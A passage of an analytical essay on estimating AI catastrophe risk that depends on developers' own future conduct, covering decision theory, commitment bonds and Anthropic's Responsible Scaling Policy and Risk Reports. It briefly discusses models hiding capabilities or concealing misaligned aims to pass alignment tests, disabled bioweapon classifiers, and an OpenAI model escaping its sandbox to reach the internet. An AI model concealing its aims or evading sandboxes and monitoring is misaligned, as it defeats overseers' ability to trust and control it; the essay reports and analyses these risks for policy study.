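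His other reason is that bets on one's own acts don't show how likely one thinks those acts are, as bets on rain do. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, illustrates this with numbers that also fit the company. Suppose keeping the safeguards costs $4 million more than dropping them. If a bet costs $10 million and pays $15 million if the company keeps them, the $5 million gain exceeds that extra cost, so the company should take the bet and keep the safeguards. A bet that costs $4 million and pays $6 million has the same odds, but the gain is only $2 million, so the company should refuse it. Its willingness to bet depends on what the safeguards cost, not on how likely it is to keep them.

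Isaac Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Suppose the managers prefer to keep the safeguards. They can guarantee winning a bet that they will, so they should pay any price up to the full prize. If bets measure probability, the managers must then be certain that they will keep the safeguards. But Levi holds that an act stops being an option for someone who is certain not to do it. Dropping the safeguards would therefore no longer be an option, and the principles of rational choice would have nothing left to rule out. Levi calls probabilities for one's own acts a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, though he does not call them incoherent in themselves.

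None of this supports reporting 1% as the overall risk. Spohn noted that anyone who excludes probabilities for acts must also exclude unconditional probabilities for whatever depends on those acts, because the probabilities for the acts can be worked out from them. In the example, the risk is 1% if the company keeps its safeguards, 6% if it doesn't, and 2% overall, so the chance that it keeps them is (6% − 2%) / (6% − 1%) = 80%. By the same formula, a company that reports an overall risk of 1% has put the chance that it keeps its safeguards at 100%. If it refuses to put odds on its conduct, it can publish only the two conditional estimates, 1% and 6%.

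### Three replies

Rabinowicz attributes the problem to betting. The offer of a bet can change a person's reasons for acting, so betting on one's own conduct is a bad way to measure its probability, though that probability may still exist. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if falling asleep would win him a million dollars, he might lie awake worrying about it.

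Hájek also thinks people usually have good evidence about what they will choose, including their own past choices and those of similar people in similar situations. A rational person does not have to be certain of staying rational, though Levi's argument relies on that certainty. Rabinowicz adds that such odds can be useful because an unattractive option that someone is unlikely to choose deserves less thought. If a manager had good grounds yesterday for putting the chance of a lapse at 20%, the start of a meeting about it is no reason to discard the figure.

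The philosopher James Joyce also rejects Levi's thesis but grants part of the motivation for it. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote his view that a rational agent who is deliberating may "legitimately ignore" evidence about what she is likely to do. They consider his dispute with Levi largely verbal, because Joyce counts intentions as a kind of belief and Levi does not. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, thinks that a deep puzzle remains and that Hájek overlooked the most plausible version of the thesis he attacked.

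Joyce's concession applies to the company. Managers deciding today whether to keep the safeguards can ignore statistics on how often companies drop them, because their decision depends on what would follow from each choice. But they have to take those statistics into account when they tell the public how large the risk is over three years.

### Does the argument apply to a company?

Even defenders of the argument mostly limit it to choices that someone is making now. Rabinowicz quotes Levi as allowing agents to assign probabilities to choices they will face later, since those choices are not yet available to them. According to Liu and Price, the philosopher Frank Ramsey thought that people could predict their own future acts, but only by "dissociating one's future self". In a company's case, different people may literally be making the future decisions, since in three years it may have a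 different chief executive, board and owners.

Spohn is stricter about later acts, but under his view the company still has something to estimate. If he says he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, he means that he is unlikely to face a situation in which shorts would be the best choice, such as unusually warm weather or an offer of 1,000 marks to wear them. Similarly, the outsider's 20% would be the chance of circumstances in which dropping the safeguards looks best to whoever is in charge, for example because a rival has released a better model or the company is running out of money. An assessor can list such circumstances, estimate how likely each one is, and watch for them.

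A company also has many members, and few of them decide on its safeguards. The safety staff who write a risk report can forecast what the board will do, and a director can forecast the other directors' votes. Hájek finds Levi's thesis especially implausible for groups, which deliberate and hold beliefs without a first-person experience of doing so. Liu and Price imagine an agent whose digital assistant tracks the odds on the agent's own acts. A company can give that job to a risk team or an outside auditor.

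Levi's argument still partly applies to decisions made today that affect later conduct. Suppose the board is deciding whether to admit inspectors, and the chance that the developer keeps its safeguards is 80% without them and 98% with them. Like the legislator voting on a rule, the board needs both figures, but it doesn't need to forecast its own vote.

### How nuclear engineers put odds on their own staff

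Nuclear engineers have estimated the probability of human error since at least the 1970s, using a method called human reliability analysis. Their event trees for accidents include operator mistakes as well as pump and valve failures, and companies that run reactors use such figures for their own employees. The best-known version of the method comes from a 1983 handbook by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An analyst breaks a task into steps, gives each step a probability of error and adjusts it for conditions such as stress, training and the layout of the controls.

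The analyst must then consider whether one error makes another more likely. Suppose an operator misreads a gauge 1% of the time, and a colleague who checks the reading also makes a mistake 1% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would get it wrong once in 10,000 readings. But the colleague may trust the operator or be misled by the same badly placed gauge. For what Swain and Guttmann call high dependence, the probability of a second error after a first is

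(1 + N) / 2,

where N is the probability of the second error on its own. The colleague then misses about half of the operator's mistakes, and both get it wrong about once in 200 readings.

The same calculation shows how much requiring a second executive's approval might reduce the risk. Suppose two executives must both agree before the AI company drops its safeguards, and each would agree 20% of the time. If their decisions were independent, the chance of a lapse would be 4% and the overall risk 1.2%. But both executives face the same rivals and investors. With high dependence between their decisions, the second agrees 60% of the time when the first does, so the chance of a lapse is 12% and the overall risk is 1.6%.

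The nuclear method mainly covers people who make mistakes while trying to follow a procedure, such as an engineer who forgets to switch monitoring back on after a repair. It is less suited to deliberate choices, such as managers dropping a safeguard to catch up with a competitor. Reactor operators also repeat many of the same tasks and practise for emergencies in simulators, which gives analysts some data, although analysts can still reach very different figures for the same task. An AI developer may face the decision to drop a major safeguard only a few times, so the outsider's 80% must rest on much less evidence.

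### Professor Procrastinate

A company that has estimated its chance of a lapse must still decide how much that estimate should guide what it does today. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter examined this kind of problem in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986), using the case of Professor Procrastinate. He is invited to review a book and is the best person to do it. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, someone else will write a less good review.

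The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a similar case about an invitation to an ex-partner's wedding. The best thing is to go and be pleasant, but a guest who would get drunk and ruin the day might do better to stay at home. In both cases the person can do the best thing but would freely fail to.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone deciding what to do should treat such foreseeable failures as fixed. Actualists such as Jackson and Pargetter say they should. They judge an option by what the person would do after choosing it, so the professor should accept only if he would write the review. Possibilists say people should not treat failures within their control as fixed. On their view, the professor can accept and write the review, so he ought to do both.

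Suppose the company has not yet trained its model. It plans to train the model now and secure it later, when the engineers have time. The model would bring a benefit of 3 units, and a catastrophe would bring a loss of 100. For simplicity, we assume the company faces no risk if it does not train the model.

| What the company does | Benefit | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model and secures it | 3 | 1 | +2 |
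| Does not train the model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trains the model and never secures it | 3 | 6 | −3 |

A possibilist would tell the company to train the model, because the company could secure it afterwards. An actualist would first ask whether the company would do so, and would advise against training if other work would keep taking priority over security.

Actualism seems to make impossible demands, because it implies both that the professor ought to refuse and that he ought to accept and write the review. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations*, a 2009 blog post, quotes Jackson and Pargetter's answer that the professor ought to refuse only because he would not write the review. If he accepted and wrote it, that reason would no longer hold, and he would have done everything he ought to do. Similarly, the company could remove the case against training by securing its model.

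In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter also distinguish judging options from selecting which options to judge. The right set of options depends on the question. "Should the company train and secure the model?" is about a whole plan, while "should it train the model?" is only about the first step. Levi likewise denies that making a series of decisions is equivalent to choosing a complete strategy at the start. Today, the board can approve the whole plan but carry out only the training.

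In practice, nobody knows for certain whether the company would secure the model. *Probabilism* offers a third position for people who think free choices require an open future. With p as the chance that the company secures the model, the expected value of training is

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3.

Training is worthwhile if p is above 60%. At the outsider's 80% it is worth 1 unit, so the outsider could support the decision to train and still object to the reported risk of 1%. The threshold rises with the size of the possible loss. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200 units, p must be above 90% for training to be worthwhile, and the outsider's estimate is too low.

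Actualists and possibilists disagree about what the company ought to do, but they have no reason to disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. A possibilist who thinks the company should train the model should still accept that training it carries a 2% risk of catastrophe if there is a 20% chance that the company will never secure it.

### Two ways to misuse the forecast

Assuming good conduct halves the reported risk in the example, and it can also lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a catastrophe would be a loss of 100 units and the company has only a 50% chance of securing its model. Training then has an expected value of −0.5, so the company should not do it. Managers who assume they will secure the model will still value training at +2, however poor their record is, because their record does not enter the calculation.

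Predicting one's own lapse has the opposite danger. Critics of actualism object that it lets people escape duties through their own faults, since the professor is excused from the review by his laziness. A company could use its forecast in the same way. Its managers might argue that there is no point in paying for safeguards they would probably abandon, or treat a 20% chance of a lapse as a fact about the industry for which nobody is to blame. One protection is to show how much of the risk comes from the company's own conduct:

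2% = 1% + 0.2 × 5%

The last term is one percentage point, half of the total, and the company could remove it by keeping its safeguards.

A forecast can also change the conduct it describes. Employees who read that the company has a 20% chance of dropping its safeguards may take this as permission or become determined to prove the forecast wrong. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that even someone with full information about a free agent could not always predict what the agent will do. One difficulty is that an agent who sees the prediction can decide to defy it. The company's forecasters should therefore try to predict what will happen after the board has read their report.

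### Turning a later choice into a present one

The managers can avoid part of the problem by acting now to make a later lapse difficult. The simplest way is to secure the company's systems before training the model. The company then doesn't have to rely on its future managers to build the protection, though they must still maintain it. The professor could do the same by writing the review before he accepts the invitation. A regulator can enforce this order by refusing permission to train until an inspector has checked the security.

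For safeguards that need continuing work, the company can put up a bond, a sum of money it loses if it drops the safeguards. This is in effect a bet on its own conduct. Such bets are poor measures of probability because they change what people do, but they are useful as commitments for the same reason.

Suppose dropping the safeguards would cost the company $10 million in lost reputation, so future managers will drop them only if doing so saves more than that. There is a 20% chance that it will. The company now places a $40 million bond with an independent trustee, who must give the money away if the safeguards lapse. If the trustee is certain to enforce the bond, dropping the safeguards pays only if it saves more than $50 million. If the chance of enforcement is 50%, the expected penalty is $20 million, and dropping them pays if it saves more than $30 million.

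| What the company does today | Saving needed to make a lapse pay | Chance of such a saving | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes only a promise | $10 million | 20% | 2.0% |
| Posts a bond with a 50% chance of enforcement | $30 million | 8% | 1.4% |
| Posts a bond with certain enforcement | $50 million | 2% | 1.1% |

The board can choose among these rows at today's meeting. It doesn't need odds on whether it will post the bond, because it is making that decision now. The table already includes the odds on what later managers will do. Once the board has posted the bond, outsiders can check that it did so, which gives them a much stronger reason to lower their own estimates than a promise would.

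The bond has to be large compared with what the company could gain by breaking its commitment. A developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue might treat $40 million as a small fee for dropping a costly safeguard. A commitment can also tie a company to a safeguard that turns out to be useless, so the terms need to let the company switch to a better one if someone outside the company agrees that it is better. If that person approves whatever the managers ask for, or the trustee always gives the money back, the bond has no effect and the risk is still 2%.

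## What do developers' published risk assessments hold fixed?

In his November essay, Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do, and he rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Anthropic's assumptions about those choices are the easiest to examine, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, requires it to publish regular Risk Reports. Williams and Freund wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI in their own names, that no other leading AI company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

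### From a promise about risk to a plan for one company

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Read literally, this promise fixed the outcome. If the safeguards were not good enough, Anthropic would have to pause, whatever its rivals were doing.

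A footnote allowed an exception to the promise. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, widened the exception so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Many readers still took the pause as binding, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct them.

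Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, makes the dependence on rivals explicit. It separates what Anthropic expects to do "regardless of what any other company does" from what it recommends for the whole industry and will not promise to do alone. It cites a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

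As Williams and Freund explain, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but admitted that crossing it was getting harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

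Anthropic made four smaller revisions between April and July and kept the split between its own plans and its recommendations for the industry. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the gap between the two depends on how capable the AI is. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain its existing safeguards and expects to meet the industry recommendation as well. The recommendation for models that could automate AI research is much harder to meet. Developers should show that even a malicious chief executive with full access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, and they would probably need security strong enough to stop theft by governments. For these models, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and systematic alignment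 tests, but says it cannot guarantee the safety of such advanced AI by itself.

The recommendations describe what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi infers that if Anthropic does less than this, its efforts are presumably not enough to keep people safe. He reads the policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, and advises others not to rely on it as a set of commitments.

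Anthropic has a short record of carrying out such plans. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that it calls ambitious but achievable. In February it set itself the goal of matching, by January 2027, everyone in its bug bounty programme at finding ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. This is useful evidence for estimating how the company will act in future, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result. It is also only weak evidence about goals that would require the company to give up its place at the front.

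### What "absolute risk" assumes

For each kind of threat, Anthropic must analyse the "remaining absolute risk", the risk left after its safeguards. It may not subtract the risk that rivals would cause anyway. The assessment is conditional on the safeguards in place on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic publishes a new report every three to six months.

The policy does not require Anthropic to keep every safeguard for that long. When a report describes a safeguard, the company must either follow that description or track noteworthy departures and report them, generally in the next report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk, but this does not apply to temporary changes. If Anthropic dropped a safeguard the day after a coverage date, the public might not find out for about seven months.

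The models may change a lot in six months. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. At that pace, a report that stays current for six months has to cover about as much progress as Anthropic previously made in a year. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising separate analyses of significantly more capable or more dangerous models between reports.

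Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* shows how much of the reassurance comes from safeguards. Its argument about misaligned AI consists of eight claims, five of which are shortened here. "Pervasive" misalignment affects a model's behaviour generally, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears only in certain circumstances.

| Claim | Mostly about | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Models probably lack strong covert abilities | The models | Models hiding what they can do |
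| Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | The models | Tests that miss it |
| Safeguards will probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Anthropic's conduct | Monitoring or restrictions not working |
| Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Anthropic's conduct | The same |
| Anthropic has considered the right threats | Anthropic's judgement | A danger nobody listed |

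The safeguards include automated monitoring of what models have done, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code review, and sandboxes (computing environments that keep a model away from outside systems).

The second claim rests on four weaker arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment tests. Each argument is supposed to show that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they are supposed to show that it is "very unlikely". They add less to one another if they could all fail for the same reason. A model that is good at concealing its aims could pass the alignment tests, and earlier models may have looked safe because they passed similar ones.

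The two kinds of misalignment also depend on safeguards to different degrees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of pervasive misalignment is 2% and safeguards would stop 60% of the resulting catastrophes. The chance of dangerous context-dependent misalignment is 20%, but safeguards would stop 95% of those. If either kind would cause a catastrophe when nothing stopped it, the risks are:

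- Pervasive: 2% × 0.4 = 0.8%
- Context-dependent: 20% × 0.05 = 1%

Without the safeguards, the two estimates rise to 2% and 20%. They looked similar with the safeguards in place, but the first came mostly from a belief about the models and the second from a belief about the company.

Risk also depends on who uses a model. Anthropic released its most capable model in June in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted but is available only to a small number of trusted partners. The low-risk assessment of alignment in the system card includes a qualification about Fable 5's wider release. Anthropic's February Risk Report had considered sabotage inside other AI developers and inside major governments, which is a danger only if those organisations rely on the model.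 Neither route was among the six routes to catastrophe listed in Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low" but not negligible, and argued that this would also hold for future models within a stated scope. The April assessment lists observations that could change its conclusion. Readers can use the scope and the list to judge when to stop relying on an estimate, which they couldn't do from a rating alone.

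### Why did the ratings rise?

Between February and August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the ratings for two of the four threats rose, neither above "low". Anthropic thought the evidence on misalignment could still plausibly support "very low", so the change does not establish that the danger increased.

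Anthropic's listed limitations mainly concern facts it does not know. Models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, may realise more often that they are being tested, and may change suddenly as they get bigger. Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. A company's risk rating would rise if it became less sure about these facts, even if its safeguards stayed the same, but it would also rise if the safeguards got worse. The word "low" does not separate these two causes. A report that gave one rating with safeguards working and another with them failing would show which had changed.

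Automated research raises the different problem of whether an assessment covers only existing models. Webull reported that in August Anthropic rated this risk as low and said its models did not meet the threshold for further safeguards, though it was less confident than before because its tests had stopped registering improvements. Under version 3.4, the company reaches the threshold if AI could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects the pace of AI progress to double for reasons that plausibly include automation.

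On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this claim on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says Anthropic does not think that model meets the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The system card assesses one fixed model, while the prospectus makes a forecast about the company, including models it has not yet built.

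### Safeguards that were switched off

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. The August report also revealed that these classifiers had not been working as readers of the previous report would have assumed. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they had been off on the platforms where contractors rate AI models' answers.

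The gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, and about 50,000 vetted contractors used the platforms. The Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) explains that a setting meant only for Anthropic's staff turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the conversations never reached the company's monitoring systems. Staff could find them only by going back to the raw transcripts.

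An AI model that Anthropic used to search those transcripts flagged 1,197 as suspicious, 757 of them from the company's own teams. Staff read 62 closely and found no clear malicious use. In a separate case in April 2026, several contractors obtained a key that gave them access to models including Mythos Preview, which ran without the biological classifiers for about two weeks.

The February report appeared while the classifiers were still off, and it did not address the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Its conclusion about biological weapons therefore depended on protection that was not in place everywhere. Nobody at Anthropic had chosen to drop the safeguard, so the failure was more like a nuclear operator's mistake than a board's decision to abandon a promise. The managers did not know that anything was wrong, so neither a commitment from them nor a financial bond would have prevented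 it.

Anthropic said the discovery made it think other unknown problems were more likely. A simple calculation shows how large that effect can be. Suppose a company relies on ten safeguards. An outsider thinks it is equally likely to be very careful, so that each safeguard has a 1% chance of being off somewhere, or only moderately careful, so that each has a 10% chance. The outsider checks one safeguard and finds it off. The chance that the company is very careful falls to

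0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10) = 9%.

The chance that at least one of the other nine is off rises from 35% to 56%, even though nobody has inspected them. Regular inspections that find the others working would bring the figure back to 35%, but repairing the first fault does not.

Sandboxes can fail as well. In September, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to the internet, the kind of access a sandbox is meant to prevent. An assessment that treats isolation as certain leaves out the accidents that matter most in a test of dangerous abilities. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number that Amodei considers typical of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. Most were probably minor, but "the security controls are in place" can describe systems in very different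 conditions.

Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing all this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says he would have expected mistakes at least this bad, but not that the company would report them all, so he was slightly reassured, provided it had not left out the worst. The company also published a review by its own Mythos 5 model, which described the report as mostly candid but one part as more reassuring than the full record justified.

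Outside reviewers have so far had little chance to check whether the safeguards are on. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers with only a document can judge whether the argument works if the safeguards are on, but someone has to inspect the systems to confirm that they are. The embedded evaluators promised in September might do this.

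### When a developer subtracts its rivals' risk

Anthropic may also use a marginal risk analysis, which it defines as an argument that its own risks are relatively lower in view of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on such an analysis to proceed, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must still acknowledge when its own models pose a significant absolute risk.

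The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who choose some of the directors. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report. This requirement is a real check on an argument that is convenient for the company, but the company decides whether the industry's risk is high and whether the argument played a major role.

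A marginal analysis leaves out more risk for some kinds of danger than for others. Suppose five companies each offer a model that would give a terrorist group the help it needs, and the chance of a catastrophic attack is 5% as long as at least one model is available. Each company poses an absolute risk of 5% but a marginal risk of zero, because the group would use another company's model instead. The marginal risks add up to zero, even though the companies could remove the 5% risk by acting together.

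Suppose instead that each company has an independent 1% chance of losing control of its own AI, with catastrophic results. The total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Each company's marginal risk is 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or 0.96%, and the five add up to 4.8%, nearly the total. Marginal analysis therefore misses much more of the total risk when rivals' models are substitutes for one another, as they may be for a terrorist, than when each company can cause a disaster on its own.

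Anthropic may also be unable to prevent the risk from a rival, while a legislature that can regulate both companies could prevent it. Even Anthropic has some influence over that risk if Amodei is right that other developers copy its safety practices.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Version 3.4 includes three commitments that take effect only in certain competitive situations. "Highly capable" means that a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

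| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
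| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these requires a delay when a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. Leading US developers are often only a few months apart, so that situation may be the usual one. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but this leaves the decision to its managers.

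They have used that freedom to be more careful than the policy demands. Anthropic has delayed its next training run and, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. Mathur adds that Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. Critics who expected the company never to pause after dropping its promise were too pessimistic. But an outsider must still assign probabilities to how long a voluntary pause will last.

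Other developers have written similar exceptions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if it could rigorously confirm that another developer had released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was looser. It recommended certain safeguards for the whole industry and said the company's adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

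OpenAI's clause starts from a high standard and lowers it when a rival behaves badly, while Anthropic now starts from a lower standard and raises it when rivals behave well or fall behind. An assessor who expects a careless rival would therefore predict that OpenAI's safeguards will be weaker than promised and that Anthropic will do no more than its own plan. OpenAI still cannot drop to the rival's level, because it must stay more protective than the rival it is reacting to. But if two developers each promised only to stay slightly safer than the other's last position, neither promise would set a minimum.

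A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice must set its criteria for acceptable risk in advance and explain in a report to the Commission's AI Office why its model meets them. It must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which comes close to requiring a list of the assumptions behind its risk estimate. A developer could satisfy this requirement by naming a failure of its monitoring, the theft of its model or a change in how customers use it.

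### Who answers for the total?

If every developer takes the others' conduct as given, each can conclude that slowing down would achieve little, and the industry can reach a level of risk that none would have chosen. Anthropic accepts that the total risk is what matters, and gives this as its reason for changing the policy. It says the best solution is probably for outside bodies to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. Meanwhile, it offers to set an example, share technical solutions and campaign for regulation.

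Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends the change on more practical grounds. According to Williams and Freund, he thinks some of the strongest security standards are impossible to meet at present and that sufficient regulation looks unlikely. In thezvi's summary, he also thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers goals that a company aspires to meet.

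Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, which would have meant falling behind; keep the promise and use the exception, which would have given it a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it was not; or drop the promise and explain why. They consider the third option the best. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

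Their reservations bear directly on the total. A pause would have been a costly and therefore credible signal that the danger was serious, and it might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would not have the same effect. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have made more commitments on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should press harder for regulation, though this criticism is somewhat weaker now that Amodei has asked Congress for binding rules.

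thezvi is glad that Anthropic admitted it would not keep its earlier promises, but thinks that breaking them has made trust harder to establish, both among developers and between developers and governments. That is a cost to the very coordination on which Anthropic now relies.

To estimate the total risk, a regulator would need absolute assessments from every company, along with the safeguards each one assumes. In the terrorism example, the regulator would receive five estimates of 5% and would have to work out that they all refer to the same attack. If it received five marginal assessments of zero instead, it could not tell that there was anything to prevent.

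## When is one overall probability still needed, and how should it be reported?

Insurers, most citizens, and small countries with no leading AI companies need an overall estimate because they cannot control the choices that the risk depends on. The government of such a country cannot set the pace of AI development in California or Beijing, but it still has to decide how much to spend on protecting its hospitals and power grid from attacks that use AI.

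People saving for old age are in the same position. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* reports that Nate Soares stopped contributing to his retirement savings about ten years ago because of the danger from AI, and that he puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 50%. He could not have decided whether to save using only the conditional claim in his book with Yudkowsky, because it doesn't include the odds that anyone will build superintelligence. If AI is very unlikely to kill everyone unless somebody builds superintelligence, he must think, given his estimate, that somebody will more likely than not build it within the decade.

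An overall probability can also help people decide how much attention a danger deserves. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers admits that he avoided the subject partly because an answer might oblige him to act. If he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he asks, could he look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it? Once he has decided to help, though, he needs to estimate how much that help would change the probability. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower it by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That reduction is the difference between two conditional estimates, and the number of lives saved would be the same whether the overall risk was 5% or 50%.

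### Comparing AI with other dangers

Governments that divide a budget among several dangers need a probability for each. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, within a hundred years. He put the chance at 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in a million for asteroids and comets. His total for all dangers was 1 in 6.

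Ord expected people to respond as the dangers grew, and he included this in his estimate because he thought that leaving it out would overstate the chance of a catastrophe. He compared the total risk to Russian roulette, suggesting that humanity was heading for a game with two bullets in the gun but would probably remove one before pulling the trigger. Without that response, the total risk would be around 1 in 3.

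For a fair comparison, every figure has to allow for human responses in the same way. If Ord had assumed business as usual for AI and a vigorous response to pandemics, AI would have looked worse partly because of that choice. His 1 in 10 is also not a reason to do less about AI, because he already assumed that people would make an effort.

A newer comparison comes from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock in which AI systems make the forecasts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that these systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5%, against 8.5% for a catastrophe from any cause. They also make forecasts about losses as small as a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People will be able to check those forecasts, which may help them judge how far to trust the ones about larger losses.

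### Asking for a policy instead of a number

Harford doubts that exchanging estimates of p(doom) is a good way to start a serious conversation. He describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not think about what kind of machine would supply it. Even with a perfect forecast of demand, the company would not have foreseen laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government could know that the overall risk is exactly 20% and still not know what to do.

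Eliezer Yudkowsky dislikes the p(doom) question and has suggested instead asking people for the minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Their answers would show how they think the danger works. Someone who says "nothing" and someone who says "a worldwide ban" have a definite disagreement to discuss, while two people who say 10% and 40% may not. To answer Yudkowsky's question, people start from an acceptable level of risk and work out the policy needed to reach it, which reverses the usual conditional estimate of the risk under a given policy.

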